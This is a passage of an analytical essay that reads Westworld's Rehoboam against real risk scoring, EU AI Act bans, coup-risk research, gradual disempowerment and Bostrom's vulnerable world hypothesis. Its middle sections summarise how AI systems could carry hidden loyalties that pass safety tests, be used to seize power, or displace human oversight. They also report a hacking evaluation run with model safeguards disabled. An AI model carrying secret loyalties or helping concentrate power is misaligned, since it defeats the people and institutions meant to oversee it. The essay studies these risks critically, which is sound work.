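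Statewatch said that the data from Greater Manchester Police covered victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The data also included "health markers", such as addiction and self-harm, which officials expected to be good predictors. In its reply to one of the requests, the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), the ministry had said it was using only the records of people with at least one conviction, for research, and would not apply the results to individuals. Both accounts may be true, since someone with a conviction may also have been a victim or a witness. But the ministry's own data protection assessment mentioned "future operationalisation", so Statewatch had reason to doubt that the work would remain only research.

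The ministry published *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) in December 2025. The study used what officials knew at the start of 2015 about 274,811 people with convictions to predict who would be convicted of serious non-sexual violence over the next nine years. Of the whole group, 4.2% were. Among the men the model flagged, about one in five were convicted of such violence. The study reports one in 15 for women, but the figure was nearer one in 22 on records not used to build the model.

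By a rough reconstruction from the published figures, the model would flag about 9,100 of the roughly 249,000 men, and about 7,300 of those flagged would have no conviction for serious violence nine years later. It would also miss more than 9,000 of the 11,200 men who were later convicted. Its overall accuracy for men was 93.5%, but a model that never flagged anyone would have reached 95.5%.

More data did not help much. Setchi and colleagues collected over 1,500 variables and found that 40 were enough. Local police records, the original reason for the project, added nothing significant, though they covered less than a tenth of the people. No health variable was among the 100 best predictors for men. The most precise predictor was violence in prison. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later, though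 roughly five in six of them did not.

The model is still research, and nobody uses it to make decisions about people on probation. But the study recommends that future official scores consider behaviour in prison, so some of its findings may affect how offenders are scored. The ministry already scores offenders with a system called OASys, which influences sentencing and supervision. Statewatch's *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* counted 9,420 assessments in a single week. Prisoners complained to Statewatch that they could not get false statements in their files corrected. The government planned to replace OASys in 2026.

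### What the European Union bans

Britain has left the European Union, whose AI Act deals directly with scores of this kind. Article 5 bans a list of practices outright, and two of the bans are relevant to Rehoboam.

Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring. It covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including predicted ones. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. It binds companies as well as governments. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of an insurer that uses unrelated information from a bank to set the price of life insurance. Ordinary credit scores remain legal if they rely on relevant financial data and follow consumer law. Fraud checks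 and higher premiums for drivers who speed also remain legal.

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality assessment. The Act's stated reason is that people should be judged on what they have actually done. The European Commission thinks the ban would cover a police force that looked for future terrorists by age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It would probably also cover a tool that rated children as likely offenders because of a sibling's or friend's score, which is close to how Chicago's first list worked.

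The word "solely" limits the ban. A system may help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime if the assessment already rests on objective facts linked to that crime. Judges may therefore use a risk tool when deciding whether to hold a suspect before trial, and the Commission's example of such a tool uses the suspect's income and employment. The ban also doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, unless someone uses them to profile individuals. Most of the permitted tools for judging individuals count as "high-risk" under the Act and must meet other requirements, such as competent human oversight. A British-style probation score would probably count as high-risk rather than banned, because it draws on convictions and an officer makes the decision.

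A footnote in the Commission's guidelines presents OxRec, a tool used by the Dutch probation service, as an example of the opportunities that crime prediction offers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an investigation later found that OxRec misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, partly because of outdated data. The service had been using it about 44,000 times a year. The Dutch justice ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it.

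Caleb would have a strong case under the ban on social scoring, because Incite uses his medical and childhood records to keep him out of work. The frozen outliers could rely on the same ban, but perhaps not on the ban on crime prediction in Article 5(1)(d). Serac locks them up because he doesn't know what they will do, and he doesn't claim they are about to commit any particular offence. Article 5(1)(d) seems not to have been written with such detentions in mind.

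He would surely claim that Rehoboam protects national security, which the Act exempts. But the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the exemption covers only systems that serve no civilian purpose, and Rehoboam also decides who gets a job. A system like Xinjiang's might escape the Act more easily, because a government could call it a security tool and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

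The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The penalties have applied since August 2025. A company that violates the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Future of Privacy Forum calls enforcement highly fragmented because it depends on many separate national authorities.

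### The case for risk scores

People who build these tools point out that somebody has to make the decision anyway. A probation officer must choose which people to see every week and which to see once a month, and without a score the officer will rely on experience and instinct. Setchi and colleagues cite research from more than 30 countries suggesting that structured tools predict violence better than professional judgment alone, and add that a score makes officers more consistent with one another. The stakes are also high. Police charged some people on probation with serious new offences in 2022/23, and by September 2024 courts had convicted 60 of them of murder.

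This is a good argument for using scores to rank people, and the British results support it, since the men whom the model flagged had about four times the average risk. Whether to act on a flag depends on what the action does to the people who were harmless. Let p be the chance that a flagged person is dangerous, B the harm that acting would prevent if so, and C the harm it does to a harmless person. Acting is worthwhile on average only if

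pB > (1 − p)C

For the British men, p is about one in five, so B has to be more than four times C. An extra appointment with a probation officer easily meets that condition if it has any real chance of preventing a stabbing. Nine years in prison does not obviously meet it, because four men who would have hurt nobody would serve the sentence for every one who would have hurt somebody. With Serac's imaginary test, B would have to be about 8,000 times C, so only preventing a catastrophe like the one he fears could justify detention.

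The formula also assumes that acting on a prediction prevents the harm. Chicago police had a list of people in real danger, and RAND found that putting them on it did not protect them. A score is only as useful as the help or supervision that follows, and the Government Office for Science reports that there is little evidence about what works for people with a fixation on violence.

The claim about fairness is weaker. A score applies the same rules to everyone, but it may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Statewatch cites the ministry's own earlier research, which found that OASys scores were less accurate for Black offenders than for white ones. The 2025 study found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how often the model wrongly flagged people, but only after adjusting for differences in their rates of violence and in the other data about them. That is a reasonable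 test of the model, but it doesn't resolve critics' objection that the data themselves are biased, for example because police stop and arrest some groups more readily than others.

The defenders' strongest point is that they can find out when they are wrong. Setchi and her co-authors left out anyone who had spent 90% or more of the nine years in custody, because a person in a cell has little chance to prove a forecast right or wrong. They could count the false alarms only because most people in the study were free. Serac freezes nine outliers in ten, so he will never learn how many of them would have done no harm.

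## Serac and the president: one man's hold over governments

Serac can keep people in cold storage for years because no government stops him. He gives orders to heads of state, although he has no army or public office and most people have never heard of him. The fifth episode explains, mostly in flashbacks, how he gained this power.

### From share prices to heads of state

Serac and Jean-Mi needed Dempsey's data, so they had to convince him that their machine worked. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia, they did this by predicting the stock market. This was a sensible choice because a forecaster can check a share price prediction within hours and profit if it is right, while a prediction of somebody's death may take decades to check.

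Years later, as The Ringer recounts, Dempsey stumbled on the rooms where Serac kept the outliers, including Jean-Mi. Serac explained that his brother had been using the machine to run scenarios that included murdering Dempsey. Dempsey was not reassured and wanted to end the partnership. Serac took him to the desert, killed him beside the wreck of an Incite plane and passed the death off as a crash. According to TV Tropes, Serac killed him to keep him from revealing Rehoboam's forecast of human extinction, which Serac believed would be more likely to come true if it were published. Dempsey had expected to survive because the machine had predicted that Serac would let him go, but Serac told him that its predictions had gaps.

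Serac then locked Dempsey's son, Liam, out. Cheat Sheet quotes Liam complaining to Dolores that he has "read access to the outer layers but nothing deeper", and that only the original architect knows what the system is doing. Den of Geek notes that Serac also hid his purchases of Delos shares behind shell companies.

Serac no longer has to prove anything when he meets the president of Brazil. The president's friends run mines in a region on the verge of a separatist uprising, and Serac tells him to halt the mining to keep the peace. Serac warns that if he refuses, Rehoboam will wreck Brazil's currency and economy. The uprising will then come sooner, one of the president's generals will overthrow him, and Serac will make the general the same offer. According to Signal Horizon's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5, Genre, Recap and Review*, Serac also threatens the president's family and promises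 to return in six weeks to talk to the new leader.

### Forecasts, money, secrecy and access

Serac's forecasts make his threat believable. Suppose the president counts the support he would lose from his friends by closing the mines as a loss of 10, and losing office as a loss of 100. He should give in if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Serac can remove him. He might not believe that of an ordinary blackmailer, but Serac has been right for years. A threat that works also takes Serac almost no effort, since he never has to carry it out.

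If the president refuses, Serac needs money to drive down Brazil's currency by selling it. Something similar happened in September 1992, when speculators including George Soros's fund sold so many pounds that Britain gave up its fixed exchange rate in a day. Brazil would be a harder target, because its currency already floats and its central bank holds large reserves. Even the richest man alive would probably have to frighten other investors into selling too, and Serac could use Rehoboam to predict when they would be nervous enough.

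Because Serac operates in secret, each leader he controls deals with him alone. The president can't easily ask voters or foreign governments for help against a man they have never heard of. If twenty presidents had shared what they knew about him, they could have arrested him.

Exclusive access to Rehoboam makes its forecasts more valuable to Serac. If he alone knows that a $100 share will be worth $110 next week, he can buy quietly and make nearly $10 on each one. If two rival funds both know it, they will bid against each other until the price is close to $110, and the forecast, though still correct, will be almost worthless to either of them. A president with his own Rehoboam could check whether the general would take the job and, if so, send him somewhere remote. Smail's *The Mystery Of 'Westworld' Villain Serac* describes Serac as the only person with total control of the system, so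 nobody he threatens can check his predictions independently.

Serac guarded control of Rehoboam much better than access to its files, so Liam's key is enough for Dolores to release every profile.

### AI that makes supporters unnecessary

Serac's plan for Brazil also depends on the general agreeing and soldiers obeying him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, asks what would happen if a person seizing power no longer needed such people. It considers AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers.

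Davidson and his co-authors start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which spreads power through society even where the law does not. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this check on power.

A head of state could replace people with machines that are openly loyal to him. He might begin with the army, arguing that a rival country is already automating its own, and insist that the machines obey him even when his orders are illegal. No soldiers would then be left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Strikes would also lose their force if machines could do the strikers' work. He could discard the people who helped him gain power, so his regime might last longer than any before it.

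The head of an AI company could instead build hidden loyalties into its systems. Suppose those systems already do most of the company's programming. The executive tells them to train the next generation to serve him secretly, that generation does the same to its successor, and eventually an army buys a descendant that passes every safety test. One compromised system can be copied into a whole workforce, whereas a spy agency must recruit its agents one at a time. *AI Integrity* (2026) puts "sophisticated secret loyalties" at the difficult end of its range of attacks, beyond making a model less reliable or giving it a simple backdoor. It also warns that executives may face unprecedented temptation if AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

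The remaining danger is exclusive access to the most advanced AI. Only a few organisations build it, and once AI can do AI research, the leader may gain a large lead over the others. Its executives, or the officials who supervise them, might then keep the best system to themselves on security grounds. One person could have millions of copies working on a plan to take power while everyone else had weaker tools. The same system could help him build hidden loyalty to him into other models. He might not need to control much of the army either, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out.

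Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to write rules that forbid their systems to help with a coup or plant hidden loyalties, and to let several independent groups test whether the systems follow them. Developers should also audit models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, adopt security measures that even senior executives can't bypass, and share their best systems with several independent bodies. Governments should make these measures compulsory and build enough expertise to check them, in the legislature as well as the executive. They should buy military AI from more than one supplier and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that a leader on the way to absolute power could remove some of these safeguards, so they urge developers and governments to start early. This should also be easier politically, because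 nobody yet knows who would gain if the safeguards were missing.

Serac's rule fits the part of this argument about exclusive access almost exactly, but it fits the part about hidden loyalty less well. Governments use Rehoboam to make policy without knowing that it serves Serac, but he never had to hide this from an inspector because nobody inspects the machine.

Serac has few machines that could replace his human helpers. People guard his facilities, treat his patients and carry out his kidnappings. To avoid objections, he hires them through the Rico app, which hides the truth from them. This is cheaper than an army of robots, but it fails as soon as one of Caleb's prisoners tells him the truth, whereas a robot would deliver the prisoner regardless.

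The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne define a coup as an illegal, open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the head of government. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) uses their definition and concludes that AI systems can contribute to a coup but can't turn an event into one merely by coordinating. So in Brazil, the general would be staging the coup and Serac would only have arranged it. Serac clearly prefers an elected president who takes orders to a general who has just seized power, because nobody looks for the man behind an elected president. The same paper points out that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders accumulate power than because soldiers overthrow them.

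### Rival developers and open models

Unlike Serac, no real company or government has the most advanced AI to itself, and competition seems likely to make a president harder to blackmail. Davidson and his colleagues reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI speeds up AI research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the warning that established firms can also squeeze out new ones by controlling computing power, signing exclusive supply deals and suing over patents.

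*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) collects figures that support both sides. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI. But in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that anybody would be able to download and run. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated company network, where a complete break-in takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the break-in once in ten attempts, while the best American models did so six or seven times. The gap was wider on a test with 41 recent flaws in browser software, where Kimi K3 never gained full control and the best closed models did so on about 20.

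The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Even so, a government with only Kimi K3 would be at a disadvantage against someone with the best closed model, though still much better off than the Brazilian president, who has nothing to check Serac's claims with.

Spreading the technology also carries risks, because a model that helps a small country find holes in its defences can help a criminal find them too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe. It also objects to the more alarming forecasts, arguing that showing a few people control AI does not show that everyone else has permanently lost power, unless one can explain why the usual means of correction would fail.

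*AI-Enabled Coups* makes a good case for the danger of a ruler with a robot army, because elections, courts and protests ultimately depend on people in uniform who may refuse to crush them, and robots could replace those people. The case is less convincing for a company executive who builds hidden loyalties into AI models. He would have to corrupt several generations of models and then get one into an army, and somebody might notice at any stage.

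### When the state gives the orders

Something like the reverse of the Brazil scene happened in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. The department withdrew the order on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

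AI companies have offices, staff and data centres where police can reach them, and the American government needed only an order to make one of them comply. Officials could presumably have seized Rehoboam from Incite's lobby if they had known what Serac was doing with it, so his secrecy protects him more than his intelligence does.

The order is less reassuring outside the United States. A government that can switch off the best models in days has some of Serac's leverage over any country that relies on them. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can afford to train their own. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, keeping open models as a fallback and pooling resources with neighbours. These measures would make a threat to cut off access less frightening, though they would not give Brazil its own Rehoboam.

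### The real Brazil

Serac assumes that he can always find a general willing to join a coup, but Jair Bolsonaro couldn't find enough of them while he was president of Brazil. In September 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court convicted him of attempting a coup to overturn his defeat in the 2022 election. Witnesses had testified that the commanders of the army and the air force refused to take part. *Did the Bolsonaro Trial Really Save Brazil's Democracy?* (Bateman and Stuenkel, 2025) discusses the case.

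This is the best real evidence that institutions can resist someone who tries to take or keep power illegally. It also fits the argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*. Commanders were able to stop the coup by refusing to support it, and judges could punish it afterwards because police officers were willing to enforce their verdict. If the army and the police had consisted of machines loyal to the president, the refusal and the verdict would have had little effect. It would therefore be dangerous to automate away this protection, which works today.

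### The voice in Serac's ear

Serac appears to be in charge until the final episode, which reveals that he repeats the words Rehoboam speaks into his implanted earpiece. Bustle compares him to a puppet. He is human, and Maeve can shoot him, though some viewers had guessed that he was only a projection of the machine because he so often turned out to be a hologram.

It's not obvious whether Serac or Rehoboam has been ruling the world. Serac chose the goal of keeping humanity alive, so he is arguably still in charge even when he follows Rehoboam's directions for reaching it. Rehoboam also shows no sign of an ambition to rule, and it deletes itself when Caleb gains command of it and tells it to.

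Serac still has his own goal, but he no longer decides how to pursue it, or even what to say next. When he killed Dempsey, he did something Rehoboam had failed to predict. At some point in the following years he stopped acting on his own judgment. The series never shows when, and perhaps there was no single moment. If Rehoboam is right in nine of every ten disagreements, Serac does best by always deferring to it, unless he can tell when it is wrong. After a few years of deferring, he is less likely to be able to tell. Nobody has taken his power from him, but the presidents who obey him are now following Rehoboam's instructions, which he reads out to them.

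*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a similar trade-off, in which AI gives a ruler more power over other people but makes the ruler more dependent on the systems and the companies that supply them. Davidson and his co-authors worry about a leader whose AI never refuses him. Serac has such an AI, and it has made him dependent too, because he has no adviser left who could tell him when it is wrong.

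### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something like this could happen to whole societies, even with no Serac and no AI trying to take over. Economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well today, it argues, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without people. This need for people may matter more than the deliberate steering, but nobody has noticed how much it matters because the systems have always had it.

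Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Firms make coffee because people want it and have wages to pay for it. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and so does people's influence over what firms produce. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose to a faster competitor that doesn't, so even managers who dislike handing decisions to AI will feel pressure to do it.

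Culture has depended on people to hold and pass on its ideas, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. This limited how harmful an idea could become. The limit weakens once AI systems can write, select and spread ideas among themselves.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to countries that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. As a hypothetical example, suppose a government gets 80% of its tax revenue from people's work. A general strike then threatens that 80%. If AI companies come to pay 90% of the tax, the same strike threatens at most 10%, and the government can wait it out.

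Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, then how to write them, and finally what existing law means. Politicians would still sign everything. Serac is an extreme example of the same arrangement, since he still sits across the table from the president but only speaks the words Rehoboam gives him.

Kulveit and colleagues think that a government trying to rescue people from an unhealthy economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income, could simply move the problem. Citizens would then rely on the state for their income, while the state would no longer need them for revenue. They add that power in one area can be used to gain power in another, as when tobacco companies spent decades influencing both law and public opinion.

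In a mild version, people would be comfortable and perhaps richer than now but have little say. In a severe one, they might struggle to afford land and energy that AI-run businesses could use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, creating faster democratic procedures and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps, because firms and countries that ignore them will gain an advantage. They say nobody has a convincing plan yet.

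Most people in *Westworld* are still needed. The economy needs Caleb to work on building sites and governments need soldiers, so the riots after the release of the profiles can hurt the people in charge. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, protesters could fill the streets while the power stations, banks and police kept working without them.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory leaves out resistance, since its feedback loops all push toward disempowerment. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects stronger opposition this time because AI threatens skilled professionals who are better placed to organise. He imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods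 depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. It could start before the technology is advanced enough to replace everybody, because the expectation of being replaced may be enough to cause it.

He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States leaves more to the market. The three are unlikely to hand over power in the same way or at the same speed.

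Kulveit and colleagues did foresee some of this, arguing that an AI-equipped state could predict unrest and stop it early, and that countries which protect human influence could fall behind those that don't. The second argument is more important but uncertain. Voters may accept keeping people in charge if it makes their country only slightly poorer, but they may have to give that up if the country can no longer defend itself. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, and Jedlička is right that the theory is overstated here.

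His examples of resistance give him less support. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters did much better and won limits on how studios may use AI, but they had leverage because the studios could not yet make films without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the source of such leverage, resistance has to succeed while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

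## Caleb's choice: the case for and against a benevolent planner

In the season's last episode, Caleb's resistance succeeds after it seems to have failed. He fights his way into Incite's headquarters to load a drive containing Solomon's strategy against Serac into Rehoboam. Maeve, who still works for Serac, takes the drive from him. Serac then tells Caleb to ask Rehoboam what the strategy would lead to. According to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Ending Explained*, the answer is mass deaths over the next six to ten years, then population collapse, and human extinction within 50 to 125 years. Caleb asks Dolores why she wanted this, but she can't speak. Serac crushes the drive under his heel, according to the Westworld Wiki.

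Dolores has prepared a second route. Serac has connected her to Rehoboam so that his technicians can search her memories for the key to the Sublime, deleting each one as they go. The last memory contains Solomon's program, which gives Caleb command of Rehoboam. Maeve changes sides, kills the guards and wounds Serac. He orders Rehoboam to call the police, but it doesn't respond. Caleb tells it to erase itself. TVLine's *Westworld Season 3 Finale Recap* (2020) quotes him explaining that Dolores gave him a choice and "the rest of the world deserves one, too".

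Den of Geek points out that Solomon's "Final Strategy" is no strategy at all, since it only removes Rehoboam and lets people act for themselves. Bernard doesn't blame Caleb for what will follow. He tells another host that it "was always going to happen" and that Serac and his brother "were just stalling it".

Caleb has therefore accepted a forecast of extinction on behalf of everyone alive. Whether he was right depends largely on how good Serac's case for the machine was.

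### Serac's argument

Serac was a boy in 2025 when a nuclear explosion destroyed Paris and killed almost everyone who knew him. *Westworld y el canon conservador* (Barría-Rodríguez, 2021), a University of Chile historian's analysis of all eight episodes, quotes the speech in which Serac remembers the explosion. Serac said that God had abandoned them. His brother Jean-Mi answered that God had never existed, and they decided to build one. In another speech, Serac compares human history to the ravings of a lunatic and boasts that it finally has an author.

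His argument has four premises:

1. Without a plan, humanity will end in catastrophe.
2. Rehoboam can foresee the catastrophe and prevent it.
3. Nothing milder would work.
4. Whoever controls Rehoboam will stay benevolent.

If all four premises are true, it is hard to object to Rehoboam on the grounds of freedom, because people who die in a nuclear war lose their freedom too. But even if each premise is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. Serac could reply that a 41% chance of saving humanity justifies a great deal. That would be reasonable if Rehoboam did little harm in the other 59% of cases, but a machine with this much power could do enormous harm if its controller were not benevolent.

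### Black balls and easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most careful version of the claim that humanity is heading for catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

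His main example is a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose a bomb had required only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and he could hardly have persuaded them to stop publishing without telling them why. No government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Eventually, hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

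Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime in advance.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
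- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Serac is certain that something like it is true. The Cold War doesn't settle the matter. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but also scholars who think the danger was always very low. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way.

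A small constant risk is enough to support Serac's case. If the chance of a final catastrophe is 1% a year, the total risk is 39% over 50 years and 72% over 125 years, the two ends of Rehoboam's forecast. But if people learn to halve the annual risk every decade, the total never rises above about 18%. Serac has to show that people can't learn to do this, and the destruction of Paris doesn't show that. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom gives part of the credit to treaties and other nonproliferation efforts, which people planned without a machine.

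### A forecast from the ruler's own machine

The forecast that humanity will die out without Rehoboam comes from Rehoboam itself. It may still be true, but Caleb has little way to check it independently. Solomon supports the forecast, saying that the world always collapsed in its projections until Serac began to remove outliers. But the same brothers built both machines, so the machines may well share the same errors.

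Waiting won't test the forecast either, because if Rehoboam keeps running and humanity survives, Serac will credit the machine. Rehoboam's successes with share prices and uprisings are weak evidence about the next 125 years.

The forecast is also too narrow for Serac's argument. It predicts what will happen if Rehoboam disappears now, during worldwide riots, after years in which it made the important decisions. A town that bans fire extinguishers and then dismisses its fire brigade during a fire will probably burn down, but it might have managed well if people had been allowed to prepare. Nobody asks Rehoboam what would happen if it handed over its work gradually.

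Even if Bernard is right that the machine could only delay the catastrophe, he is too quick to treat this as a reason not to regret its loss. Doctors also only delay death, and Bostrom notes that many people would rather have an unavoidable catastrophe later than sooner. Fifty more years would be most of a lifetime for people alive now, and somebody might use them to find a better solution. Serac, however, uses the time he has gained mainly to remove people who don't fit the plan.

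### What milder measures could do

Bostrom considers milder measures before drastic ones. Governments could slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In biology, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it, and laboratories could check their staff's backgrounds. He recommends starting with steps like these, but thinks they would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

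Bostrom is less hopeful about changing people's motives, which is close to what Serac does when he reconditions or freezes outliers. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from a technology like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether such a technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so nobody knows how many dangerous people would be too many. In the example of a thousand dangerous people, Serac's imaginary test caught 990, which would not be enough if any of the remaining ten could destroy the world alone.

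Bostrom concludes that only two things would protect civilisation against most black balls: policing that can stop almost any individual from committing mass destruction, and a global authority that can stop states from doing it. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human officer examines the recording and may send the police. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

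This proposal is alarming, and Bostrom does not say that anyone should adopt it. It is still milder than Rehoboam, because its wearers know about it and it is meant only to prevent acts that nearly everyone condemns. It doesn't choose their jobs or forbid them to marry. Even if Bostrom is right that avoiding catastrophe could require total surveillance, it would not require a profile like Caleb's.

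Serac might answer that poverty and frustration produce the people who blow up cities, so a machine meant to stop them has to manage everybody's life. Some evidence in the series supports this, since Solomon credits the removal of outliers with a worldwide fall in crime and hunger. But Rehoboam makes Caleb poorer and more frustrated than he needed to be, and Caleb ends up destroying it.

The case for the planner also depends on what caused the disaster in Paris, which the series calls only a "thermonuclear incident". If one person set off the bomb, Bostrom's policing might have prevented it. If a government did, policing individuals would have done little, and the remedy would have been a global authority. If it was an accident, it is unclear whether either would have helped. Serac treats all human disorder as one problem, so he never has to explain which danger justifies which of his powers.

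Bostrom's best argument for drastic measures is that a dangerous discovery could spread within days, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests that a state could build one in advance and leave most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. He also warns that strong surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual.

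### Mill's bridge

Barría-Rodríguez places Serac opposite John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, not merely for the adult's own good. Mill thought that people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, and that they develop good judgment by making their own choices.

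Mill gives the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide. Rehoboam has about ten years to warn Caleb, but it only tells employers that he isn't worth training. This is hardly paternalism towards Caleb, since nobody does it for his sake.

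Mill limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties". He excluded children and, notoriously, whole societies he considered backward. According to Barría-Rodríguez, Serac believes that people never reach this maturity. Serac would then be applying Mill's exception to everyone, including himself, since he tells Maeve that he lived in chaos and now chooses to obey.

Barría-Rodríguez compares Serac to Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. In a 1986 speech, Lee said that the country would not have made economic progress if his government had not intervened in very personal matters, such as who people lived next to, how much noise they made and what language they used. This is a serious reply to Mill, because Singapore did become rich, although nobody can tell how much these interventions contributed. Lee also defended the policy in public, so Singaporeans who disliked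 it at least knew what it was and who was responsible.

Mill's principle does much less to protect someone building a bomb, because bombs harm others. A defender of Rehoboam could give up all its decisions about careers and marriages and still argue for using it to prevent wars.

### Hayek and the man on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) used a similar point about officials' ignorance to argue against central planning. He argued that most of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle this week, rather than science. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and Hayek thought they could not convey all of it to a "central board", because statistics lump together things that differ in important ways. He thought the "man on the spot" should decide, using prices to learn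 what he needs to know about the rest of the world. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce.

Rehoboam seems designed to defeat this argument. It has every purchase and text message, so it doesn't need to lump anything together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that real AI may also weaken Hayek's objection by turning unwritten local know-how into data and letting a head office process far more information. They expect larger firms and less freedom for local managers, and find that the early evidence mostly fits. They also warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their chapter, agrees that this is possible. But it isn't inevitable, because a shopkeeper with a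 good AI system also makes better decisions and may need the head office less.

Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, argues that even well-meant centralisation has economic and political drawbacks. He quotes Hayek, who wrote that the kind of knowledge he had in mind "cannot enter into statistics". If Hayek is right, even an all-powerful language model could not handle that knowledge.

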